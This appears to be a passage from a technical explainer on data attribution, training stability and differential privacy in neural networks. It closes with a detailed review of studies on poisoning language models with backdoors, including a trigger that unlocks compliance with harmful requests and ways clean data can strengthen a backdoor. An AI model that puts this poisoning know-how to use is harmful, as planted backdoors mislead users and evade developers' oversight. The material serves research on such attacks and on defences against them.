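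Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, wrote an open-source version and repeated a third test, which trains GPT-2 further on Wikipedia text. The correlation over 400 retrained models was 0.983. It was 0.387 for a method that divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature as constant within each, and 0.257 and 0.184 for two methods based on the classical formula.

### Removing more examples, or related ones

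The linear approximation is accurate only near the full dataset. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the correlation between predicted and actual results fell as they removed up to 20% of the data. How quickly it falls depends on the training run. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the CIFAR-10 test with ten seeds and measured a correlation of 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5%. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the correlation stayed above 0.99 at both levels.

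These tests removed examples at random. The effect of removing closely related examples is harder to predict. Suppose we add a second copy of the fourth example (x = 3, y = 6) to the one-weight regression above, which makes the best weight 1.86. The classical formula predicts that removing both copies lowers the weight by 0.12, but the weight falls by 0.86, seven times as much. Each copy alone seems to matter little, as with the duplicate photographs in the first section.

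Predictions of the effect of removing groups of training examples can be badly wrong in size and still rank the groups correctly. Koh, Ang and colleagues found this for many kinds of groups in real datasets, but showed that it does not always hold (*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, 2019). In a one-weight regression, the true effect of removing a group is the predicted effect divided by 1 minus the group's total leverage. If every group has a total leverage of 0.5, each prediction is half the true effect and the ranking is still correct. If total leverage varies between groups, the ranking can be wrong.

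Quirke and colleagues tested targeted removal on a language model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on biology texts. Removing the 10% of tokens that the method scored as most helpful for a biosecurity test raised the loss on that test by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. The method therefore identified text that mattered for the test, but this comparison does not test whether the sum of the scores correctly predicts the size of the effect.

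One can recompute the derivatives as a dataset changes. In *GUILD*, Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use MAGIC to decide which demonstrations to collect for training a robot. They recalculate the scores after each new batch because a demonstration becomes less valuable once the dataset has enough similar ones.

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) adds higher-order terms in the data weights to the linear prediction. In the two-step example, the second-order term for removing both examples is −0.25, which corrects the prediction from 0.25 to exactly 0. Storing every term is impossible for a large dataset, so Gunn's method stores random combinations of them and uses these to estimate the effect of any small removal on any output.

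The computation and storage needed for an error of ε grow in proportion to 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. An error of 0.1 therefore requires on the order of 100 times as much computation and storage as ordinary training. The proof assumes that the terms shrink faster than exponentially as their order rises. Gunn found that this held in a few experiments with a very small language model.

### A smooth response to data weights

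A simple formula can predict the effect of removing training examples only if the model's output changes smoothly with each training example's weight, so that doubling a small change in the weight roughly doubles the change in the output. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often lack this property, and that their metagradients (gradients of the output with respect to the training setup) are frequently infinite or useless for improving that setup.

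To check a training routine, researchers train one model on the original data, a second on data shifted slightly in a random direction, and a third on data shifted twice as far in the same direction. They then compare how each weight changes between the first and second models with how it changes between the second and third. The score is 1 if every weight moves the same way both times and −1 if every weight reverses direction, and weights that move further count more.

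Three changes to ResNet-9 made the response smoother: widening the network, scaling down its final output, and normalising the signals before each activation function instead of after it. The smoothest versions were only slightly less accurate than the best ones.

Ilyas and Engstrom also found that they could work around this problem by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. This may work because it skips the early sensitive phase that Kwok and colleagues measured. However, the method then cannot predict the effect of removing an example from those first few hundred steps.

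The accuracy of these predictions also depends on the step size and the length of training. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, removed one example from a single step and compared the result with a first-order prediction. For a small image classifier, the rank correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.09 when they raised the step size from 0.00001 to 0.001. Predictions were also worse for examples used early in training, because the error builds up over the remaining steps.

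The formula also has to match the optimiser. For GPT-2 trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, the correlation was 0.73 when the formula followed AdamW's updates and 0.37 when it treated them as SGD steps. Deng and colleagues build on a method that approximates the curvature, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for MAGIC.

### Chaotic training

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tried to apply MAGIC to the whole training run of a language model with 86 million weights, trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step backwards. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.45% per step multiplies the gradient by more than 10⁵⁹, while the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3·10³⁸. For 44.7% of the blocks of training text, the computed influence was not a finite number.

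Shortening the gradient whenever it became too long kept the predictions finite but did not make them useful. Their correlation with the results of retraining was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, which is indistinguishable from chance with only 12 retrained models per seed.

The method did work over short stretches of training. In a larger model with 152 million weights, Lee and colleagues started from four saved checkpoints and differentiated through 100 further steps. The correlation was at least 0.86 for all four checkpoints and at least 0.99 for three of them. In the smaller model, the correlation over 400 steps was −0.08, although that test also used smaller batches. At the growth rate of the full run, the gradient would grow only about sevenfold over 400 steps, so overflow does not explain this failure.

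Even an exact derivative can be useless for predicting the effect of a removal. Suppose full-batch gradient descent minimizes the average loss over 1,000 examples. Each example has the two-valley loss (w² − 1)²/4, and one has an extra term, −ωw, which is removed by changing ω from 1 to 0. If w starts at 0 and the learning rate α is 0.1, then after 200 steps w is about 1 with the term and 0 without it. The derivative of the final weight with respect to ω is about 0.0005 at ω = 1 and about 190,000 at ω = 0, so neither value predicts the actual change of about 1.

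Neither prediction is close to the true difference of 1. The first extends the early growth of 10% per step indefinitely, but that growth stops once the run reaches a valley. The second describes small movements within the valley and leaves out the ridge. Small gaps also grew quickly and then levelled off in the networks that Kwok and colleagues displaced.

This may explain why MAGIC works despite the extreme sensitivity that Summers and Dinneen found. If removing 500 images had sent each retrained ResNet-9 into an unrelated valley, adding up the effects of single images could not have ranked the results with a correlation of 0.96. Those runs were therefore probably not chaotic for changes of this size, though this is inferred, because the tests of MAGIC compared losses and not the distance between twin runs. Since modest changes to the network can make the response smooth, chaos is probably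 a property of particular training routines and not of neural networks in general.

If a run is chaotic, a more accurate derivative will not help. The model's average behaviour over many seeds may still respond smoothly to the data, and Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging accurate single-run predictions would give that average response. But the averaging could take many runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the rankings of the same blocks of text had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. If each run's scores are a shared part plus independent noise, then even with a correlation of 0.09 between runs, we would need to average about 43 runs for the result to correlate at 0.9 with the shared part.

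Patterns for whole categories of data were more repeatable. Worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts were at least twice as common among the most helpful 5% and most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. Their average scores were close to zero. When Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples over eight epochs, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Adding up scores from a 100-step stretch would not have revealed this drop.

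### Many outputs at once

One backward calculation covers every possible removal of training examples, but only for a single output. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that it takes 3–5 times as much compute as training the model, so 500 test images would take as much as 1,500–2,500 training runs. The older approximate methods need more compute for one output, but hardly any more as the number of outputs grows.

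Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by calculating the influence on weighted sums of outputs. Because differentiation is linear, a backward calculation that starts from a weighted sum of the outputs' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their influence functions. An additional forward calculation then measures how strongly each output's influence function overlaps with that sum. After repeating this for several weighted sums, the method estimates each influence function as the closest combination of the sums calculated so far.

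The paper proposes two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE is designed to keep the total squared error over all the influence functions small, and SPELL is designed to predict each output well. The table shows the rank correlation between SPELL's predictions and the results of retraining, for 500 outputs with 1% of the data removed.

| Backward calculations | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | Language model, children's stories |
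|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Random mixtures reached only 0.25 and 0.32 with 50 calculations, so choosing the mixtures well helps. But reducing the computation tenfold still loses more than 60% of the exact method's correlation. With 100 calculations on CIFAR-10, MAGE reduced the relative error to 0.16, but its correlation with retraining was only 0.34. The two measures differ because outputs with large influence functions dominate the squared error, while the correlation counts every output equally.

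*Traceprop* (2026) saves computation by storing a compressed gradient for each example during ordinary training. Methods that start from a finished model need one or two further passes over the training data, which often take longer than the fine-tuning. Traceprop avoids these passes, but it estimates influence from the stored gradients instead of differentiating through the training steps.

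## Training with clipped gradients and added noise

Predicting the effect of one example fails when training is chaotic. Changing the training procedure can instead limit the effect of any single example, whatever the data. Clipping limits how far each example can move the weights, and random noise hides the remaining difference between models trained with and without that example.

### Clipping

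Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a chosen length C to length C. To limit the effect of single examples, we have to clip each example's gradient before averaging over the batch. Replacing one example in a batch of b then adds at most 2αC/b to the parameter distance in that step. This is the earlier bound on the direct effect with C in place of L, but it holds without any assumption about the loss. Even a house price mistyped with three extra zeros, which would normally produce a very large gradient, moves the weights by at most αC/b in a step.

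Later steps can still enlarge the difference between the two runs when gradients are clipped. In the example with two valleys and a ridge at 0, the differing example's gradient has length 1 at the start, so clipping all gradients to C = 0.1 makes its direct effect ten times smaller. With full-batch training, n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the runs take about 115 steps to get more than 1 apart, compared with about 70 without clipping, and they still end up in different valleys.

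On a convex loss, clipping can make a gradient step push two runs apart when the unclipped step would bring them closer. Take the loss 5w₁² + ½w₂² and two runs at (0.3, 4) and (0.8, 6), which are 2.06 apart. An ordinary step with α = 0.1 leaves them 1.8 apart. Their gradients are (3, 4) and (8, 6), with lengths 5 and 10. Clipping to length 1 turns these into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the same step now leaves the runs 2.08 apart. The run further from the minimum no longer has the longer gradient that would have brought it back faster. This cannot happen in linear models such as logistic regression, because each example's gradient is a multiple of its input, so clipping it is the same as using a different smooth convex loss.

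### What differential privacy promises

A randomised training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all twin datasets S and S′ and every set E of possible outcomes,

P(A(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(A(S′) ∈ E) + δ

The symbols ε and δ are standard, and this ε is not the uniform stability of earlier sections. As an example, E could be the set of all models that complete a certain sentence with a certain person's phone number. If training produces such a model with probability 10% when the person's record is missing, then with ε = 0.1 it does so with probability at most 11.1% plus δ when the record is present. With ε = 2, the limit is 74% plus δ. The value of δ should be far below 1/n, because a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen training example satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

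The privacy guarantee is about the probabilities of outcomes, so twin runs of a private procedure can still end far apart. For example, suppose a procedure draws a number r from a bell curve centred at 0 and returns either r or −r, depending on the data. Both outputs have the same distribution, so the procedure is perfectly private, but twin runs that share r can end 2|r| apart. Conversely, if twin runs add the same noise to their final weights, the noise does not change the distance between those weights. The noise protects an example only because outsiders do not know what value was drawn.

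Differential privacy implies uniform stability. If the loss lies between 0 and M, the expected loss on any example changes by at most (e^ε − 1 + δ)M, or about 0.105M for ε = 0.1 and a tiny δ.

### Noise on the final weights

The simplest private method is to train as usual and add noise once, at the end. Let Δ be the largest possible distance between the final weights of twin runs. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, give the standard formula for the noise. Each weight needs an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation

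σ = (Δ/ε)·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))

The usual proof of this formula requires ε to be below 1.

Argument stability is nearly the Δ we need, but it is an average over the random choices, and the formula requires a limit that holds in every run. Bassily and colleagues point out that full-batch training and SGD with a fixed order have such limits, but when SGD draws examples independently, their bound holds only with high probability. For smooth convex losses, *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses a form of Hardt and colleagues' bound that holds in every run.

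In the earlier example of SGD on shuffled data, with n = 50,000, L = 1 and α = 0.01, Δ is 0.02 after one epoch. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives σ = 0.21.

For logistic regression with input vectors of length at most 1, this noise does little harm. It changes the score x·w by a random amount with standard deviation at most 0.21. The curvature of the loss as a function of the score is at most 1/4, so the expected loss rises by at most 0.21²/8, or about 0.006. After ten epochs, Δ is 0.2, σ is 2.1 and the bound on the rise is 0.56. A model that always gives both labels equal probability has a loss of only 0.69, so this bound is of little use.

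The bound on the distance is worse for other losses. If the loss has corners, the bound can reach the diameter of the allowed region within one epoch, so the noise has to be larger than the region itself. For neural networks, the bounds are far too large to be useful. Measuring the distance between a few pairs of trained networks cannot replace a bound, because the privacy guarantee has to cover every pair of twin datasets.

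### Noise at every step

In 2016 Martín Abadi and others introduced DP-SGD, which adds noise throughout training and does not need a bound on the final distance. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of about b examples.
2. Clip each example's gradient to length C and add up the clipped gradients.
3. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation mC to each component of the sum, where m is called the noise multiplier.
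4. Divide by b and take a step of size α.

Replacing an example changes the sum in step 2 by at most 2C, whatever the current weights and loss function. The noise can therefore hide the change even if the loss is not convex.

Later steps may amplify the difference between the runs, but they amplify the noise along with it. If a step triples the distance between any two weight vectors, it triples both the gap between the runs and the spread of the noise around each, so the two distributions overlap as much as before. More generally, nothing we do to the weights can make the two distributions easier to tell apart unless it uses the differing example again.

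Each further use of the example does reveal more, so the privacy losses of the steps have to be added up. If each step is (ε₀, δ₀)-differentially private, then T steps are (Tε₀, Tδ₀)-differentially private. A sharper rule, which Ghitu and Wicker also state, takes into account that the evidence from different steps partly cancels. For δ₀ = 0 it gives a total of

ε₀√(2T ln(1/δ)) + Tε₀(e^ε₀ − 1)

for any chosen δ. With ε₀ = 0.001 and 10,000 steps, simple addition gives 10, while this rule gives 0.54 for δ = 10⁻⁶.

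Choosing batches at random lowers the total privacy loss further, provided nobody outside knows which examples each batch contained. If a step would have privacy loss ε₀ for the examples in its batch, and the batch is a random fraction q of the dataset, random selection reduces that loss to ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)). For ε₀ = 0.5 and q = 0.01, that is 0.0065.

### Why later noise can hide an early difference

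Adding up the privacy losses of all steps gives a guarantee that holds even against someone who sees the weights after every step. Usually only the final model is published. Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018) proved in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* that a difference in the data used early in training is then harder to detect, as long as the updates never move two sets of weights further apart. Short gradient steps on smooth convex loss functions meet this condition.

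Suppose the weights of two runs are a distance s apart, and both runs then take T steps on the same examples, with fresh noise of standard deviation σ added to every weight after each step. If the loss is flat, only the noise moves the weights. Each run's final weights then follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ√T in every weight, and the centres of the two distributions are still s apart. If s = σ, the centres are one standard deviation apart after one step and a tenth of a standard deviation apart after 100 steps.

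Feldman and colleagues proved that the flat loss is the worst case. They measure how distinguishable two distributions are by their Rényi divergence, which for two bell curves of equal width is proportional to (distance between centres / width)². Ignoring the constant, hiding a gap of length s with a single dose of noise of width σ gives a divergence of s²/σ². The proof divides the gap into T equal parts and hides one part at each step. Each part contributes (s/T)²/σ², for a total of s²/(Tσ²). The updates in between must be non-expansive so that they don't enlarge the part of the gap that is still to be hidden.

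If every step instead expands all distances by 10%, the centres move apart almost as fast as the curves widen. The privacy loss then stays at or above 0.21·s²/σ², however many steps follow. After 100 steps that don't expand distances, it is at most 0.01·s²/σ².

In a single pass over the data, an example used early is therefore better protected than one used late. *From Noisy Fixed-Point Iterations to Private ADMM for Centralized and Federated Learning* (2023) gives the rule of thumb that publishing only the model k steps later divides a step's privacy loss, measured by Rényi divergence, by about k. The ε in the ordinary definition of differential privacy then falls by a factor of about √k. Unlike the gain from random batches, this one does not require the order of the examples to be secret or random. The last example used gains nothing, but Feldman and colleagues suggest ending with steps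 on public data, which needs no protection, to help hide all the earlier examples.

Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the idea to many epochs. For smooth convex losses on a bounded region of diameter D, they showed that the privacy loss stops growing after a number of steps of order Dn/(αL). Twin runs need about that many steps to get a distance D apart, and the region keeps them from getting any further apart. So however long training lasts, we can assume that the runs were D apart that many steps before the end, and add up only the privacy losses since then. With n = 50,000, D = 2, L = 1 and α = 0.01, the threshold is about 10 million steps, or 200 epochs with one example per step. For strongly convex losses, the threshold grows like log n instead of n.

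Altschuler and Talwar doubt that such arguments can work without convexity, because runs on opposite sides of a ridge move apart. Clipping can also be an obstacle, since a clipped step may increase the distance between two runs even on a convex loss, as in the quadratic example above.

### The cost in accuracy

Noise makes learning harder, and more so in models with many weights. For convex losses with corners, Bassily and colleagues proved that SGD with noise and about n² steps reaches an excess test loss of order

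1/√n + √(d log(1/δ))/(εn)

where d is the number of weights, and L and the radius of the allowed region are 1. No private method can do better in the worst case, up to constant factors. The first term is there even without privacy. With n = 50,000, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, it is 0.0045. The second is 0.0024 for a thousand weights and 0.074 for a million.

Language models have far more weights but are also trained on far more data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, used DP-SGD to train a Google model with a billion weights from scratch. When Google released it that year, it was the largest language model with public weights that had been trained with differential privacy from the start.

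Sinha and colleagues used batches of about 518,000 text sequences. The noise added to the sum of the gradients does not depend on the batch size b, so dividing by a larger b leaves less noise in each step. With their noise multiplier of 0.614, the noise in the averaged gradient had a total length of about 0.04C across a billion weights. With batches of 500, it would have been about 39C, while the averaged gradient itself is at most C long. To make such large batches feasible, they shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens.

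The guarantee, ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1·10⁻¹⁰, protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. Training on a sequence, rather than blanking it out, can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e², or about 7.4, apart from δ. A person or a document may have much less protection, because a long document fills several sequences and some documents appeared up to seven times in the data. For a text that fills seven sequences, the limit is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

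The table compares the model's scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
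| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on general knowledge, where it has to remember particular facts. Clipping and noise may not be the only cause, because VaultGemma also uses the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2. To measure their effect fairly, we would need to compare VaultGemma with the same model trained without them.

Sinha and colleagues tested the model for memorisation by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near-exact copies, while every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy produced some.

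Privately fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model reduces accuracy much less. In classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, Ghitu and Wicker's private fine-tuning came within 4 points of the 94.3% accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning achieves. But as Sinha and colleagues warn, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. The model may already have memorised private text during pretraining.

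### An interval for every weight

Differential privacy limits probabilities over all possible datasets. For one dataset and one fixed set of random choices, we can compute a range that is certain to contain each final weight if up to k examples change. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) compute these ranges during training, using a method they have developed since 2024. They fix the initial weights and the order of the data, as in twin runs.

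Every weight starts with an interval of zero width. Each training step then updates the intervals in three stages:

1. Given the current intervals for the weights, compute an interval for every component of each example's gradient. This covers the effect of all earlier changes to the data.
2. Allow for k replacements in the current batch. For the upper limit of a component, leave out the k examples with the smallest upper limits and add k times the largest value a gradient component can have. The lower limit works the same way in reverse.
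3. Divide by the batch size and subtract α times the resulting interval from the interval of the weight.

The second stage needs clipping because an arbitrary new example could otherwise have an arbitrarily large gradient. Sosnin and colleagues clip each component of the gradient to between −κ and κ. Clipping is unnecessary if examples are only removed.

The intervals always contain the true weights, but they can be much too wide. For a single weight with the loss ½(w − y)² and α = 0.1, each ordinary step multiplies the gap between two runs by 0.9. The interval method treats the weight and its gradient as independent, so it combines the largest weight with the smallest gradient, and the interval becomes 1.1 times as wide. Over 100 steps, the true gap shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size, while the interval grows almost 14,000-fold. The factor of 1.1 is 1 + αβ, which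 we would also have to assume for a non-convex loss.

Exact calculation avoids this but is very slow. For a model with 10 weights, trained on 128 points in 14 batches, Sosnin and colleagues used an optimisation program to find the true range of every weight when one label may be flipped. The widths of these ranges added up to 15.3, compared with 340 for the simple intervals. Computing them took 54 minutes, while the simple intervals took two seconds.

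For larger models, the intervals stay useful mainly when training is short, batches are large and few layers are trained:

| Task | What was trained | Changes to the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting household electricity use | a network with one hidden layer of 50 units | small shifts to as many as 10,000 examples, a full batch | the limits on the error remain informative |
| Detecting disease in retinal scans | only the last layer of a pretrained network | fewer than 600 wrong labels per batch of 6,000 | guaranteed accuracy stays above that of the pretrained network |

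Wider and deeper networks gave weaker guarantees. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, an older method that trains 3,000 separate models and combines their votes gave stronger guarantees throughout, though it took about 20 hours instead of a few seconds.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker use the intervals to bound the expected gap between training and test loss. Their bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones that are also guaranteed to hold, but they too become loose as networks get deeper or training gets longer. When they applied the method to large language models, they trained only a small classifier on the models' outputs and left the models unchanged.

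The intervals can also set the amount of noise to add to the final weights, so the first private method can be used for models without a known Δ. The width of the intervals depends on the dataset, so noise scaled to it could itself reveal information about the data. Ghitu and Wicker therefore compute intervals for several values of k, scale down the widths that allow for more changes, and use the largest result. Their models are tiny because the required noise grows with the number of weights. One has 45 weights and distinguishes five handwritten digits, and others are linear models that classify film reviews using 8 features.

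When both methods used the same training settings and privacy losses were simply added up, the interval method was often more accurate than DP-SGD. But carefully tuned DP-SGD matched the accuracy of ordinary training at ε = 1 on both tasks. To do so with δ = 0, the interval method needed ε = 15 for the digits and ε = 5 for the reviews.

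## A few deliberately chosen documents in a language model's training data

Limits on the influence of single examples matter most when someone chooses the examples to do harm. Language models learn from web text, and anyone can publish on the web, so an attacker can get documents into a training set without access to the developer's computers, which security researchers call data poisoning. Uniform stability limits the effect of replacing one training example with such a document, but on-average stability does not.

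### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how many documents an attacker needs to create a backdoor. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Here, the attacker wants the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

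The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and their datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Larger models got more data, at about 20 tokens per weight, and Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination with three seeds.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of all sizes, after they had seen about the same number of poisoned documents.

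A second experiment continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, adding poisoned examples to teach it a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. The share of poisoned data ranged from 0.1% to 5%. At every share, the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which normally refuses harmful requests, to comply with them when the trigger was present. With one epoch and a constant step size, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. For the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a success rate above 80% took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes they tried. According to a formula they fitted to these runs, 100 times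 as much data requires only about five more poisoned examples, though they warn that other formulas could fit about as well.

The experiments cover only a few simple backdoors, and Anthropic's summary limits the result to such backdoors and low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours, such as harmful actions by an AI agent, need more documents. They also did not test whether backdoors learned in pretraining survive a realistic version of the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant.

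### Why the factor 1/n may not help

For SGD on smooth convex losses, the expected parameter distance between twin runs is at most (2L/n)Σα_t. The factor 1/n implies that 20 times as much clean data makes each document 20 times less influential only if the number of steps stays the same. A run on the larger dataset would then use only a twentieth of its documents.

In a single pass with one example per step, T equals n. With a constant step size, the sum Σα_t is αn, and the bound becomes

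(2L/n)·αn = 2αL

The bound does not depend on the dataset size n. When n is larger, each step is less likely to use the differing document, but there are proportionally more steps, so the run still uses the document exactly once. Adding clean data therefore does not shrink the document's direct effect. For k documents the bound is 2αLk, and with batches of b examples it is 2αLk/b. With L = 1, α = 0.01 and one example per step, 250 documents can move the weights by up to 5, whether the dataset has 50,000 examples or 50 million.

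A small regression shows how a fixed number of examples can be enough. Suppose that one weight affects the output only when the trigger is present. Each of the k poisoned examples has the loss ½(w − 1)² in this weight, and the clean examples do not affect it. Every poisoned example then closes a fraction α of the remaining distance to 1, so a run that starts at 0 ends one pass at

w = 1 − (1 − α)^k

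With α = 0.01, this is 0.10 for 10 poisoned examples, 0.63 for 100 and 0.99 for 500. The formula does not contain n.

The result changes if something pulls the weight back between poisoned examples. With weight decay of strength 0.001 and 100 poisoned examples spread evenly through the data, the weight ends at about 0.52 when the dataset has 50,000 examples and about 0.09 when it has a million. Strong convexity similarly keeps the general bound from exceeding 2Lk/(γn), so the bound shrinks as the dataset grows.

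The bound 2αLk is therefore consistent with what Souly and colleagues found but does not predict it, because an upper limit is equally consistent with the documents having no effect. The bound also assumes convex losses and SGD, whereas language models have non-convex losses and are usually trained with Adam or a similar optimiser.

Poisoned examples had less effect in the fine-tuning experiments when the step size was smaller, which is consistent with the bound. When Souly and colleagues reduced the step size for GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. If success depended only on αk, the number would have risen to 320. For Llama, putting the poisoned examples last worked well with a constant step size, provided there were at least 100 of them. This worked much less well when the step size fell steadily towards zero, because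 the last examples then had very small direct effects.

### Later training on clean data

Later training on clean data can weaken the effect of a poisoned document, even if clean data does not reduce the document's direct effect. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text alone, the success rate of the language-switching backdoor fell slowly, in one test roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. A logarithmic decline is about as large between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000. This may be why much longer stretches of clean data between poisoned documents made so little difference.

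Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour removes it faster. To imitate safety training, Souly and colleagues trained the backdoored models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples lowered the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In the pretrained 6.9-billion-weight model, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied a subtler change, in which comments inserted into public discussions favour one of two entities. When 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned, a model with 65 million weights preferred the favoured entity in 73.9% of cases, compared with 55.3% for a model trained on clean data. About 40% of this shift remained after instruction tuning. Pretraining shifted models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights about as much, but less than 15% of their shift remained after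 instruction tuning.

The size of the dataset matters for memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into pretraining data up to 256 times each. For the same number of copies, models with 8 billion weights remembered the inserted text less well after training on 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion. In a smaller model, text inserted only in the first quarter of training left no measurable trace by the end, while text inserted only in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread throughout.

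Dilution works here but not against the backdoors, possibly in part because Souly and colleagues mostly enlarged the model together with the dataset. Larger models memorise text after fewer repetitions, as Wei and colleagues also found, and this could offset the dilution. Model size cannot be the whole explanation, because the models with 600 million and 2 billion weights were about as easy to poison with half the usual amount of data as with double the usual amount.

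The trigger's rarity may also matter. Ordinary web pages contain names, places and sentences much like those in a biography, so training on them can overwrite what the model learned from the biography. A rare trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean text, so training on clean text may leave what the model learned about the phrase mostly intact. In the regression above, the biography corresponds to a weight that clean examples pull back, and the trigger corresponds to one that they never change.

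In some fine-tuning attacks, too, the share of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their number. The forum post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes poisoned data that makes a model more favourable to a chosen subject. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. This comparison alone does not show that the share matters more, because the attack might have reached its full strength with 2,000 poisoned examples.

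### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that were plain lists, so the data contained no German. Every prompt in this poisoned set included the name Michael. After they fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German when asked ordinary questions that mentioned Michael.

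They then added 100,000 number lists that the same model had generated without the German instruction, in response to prompts with other names or no name. The rate of German answers rose to 72.0% for questions mentioning Michael and stayed at 0% for questions that didn't mention him. Longer training does not explain the change, because training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German.

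Neither kind of data has this effect by itself. In training sets of 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% when the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. Adding up the effects of each kind, measured separately, would predict no German.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a ridge regression. Let u be the part of the unusual behaviour that the model attributes to the task of continuing number lists, and v the part that it attributes to the name. The n_p poisoned examples contain both task and name, so they pull u + v towards 1. The n_c clean examples contain only the task, so they pull u towards 0. Training minimises

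n_p(u + v − 1)² + n_c·u² + a·u² + c·v²

where the last two terms are a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty on the name is much larger (c is far above a), because a name is a small part of a prompt and needs a larger change in the weights to have the same effect. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

v = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the name but not the task, so the answer depends on v. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, v is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. Without clean data, the penalty makes the model rely almost entirely on the task. The clean examples rule this out and leave the name as the only explanation.

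The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. The backdoor also requires a minimum amount of poisoned data, about 500 examples alongside 100,000 clean ones. The optimiser matters too. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor with AdamW but never with plain SGD. The regression leaves out the optimiser, and it does not explain why Gemma learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

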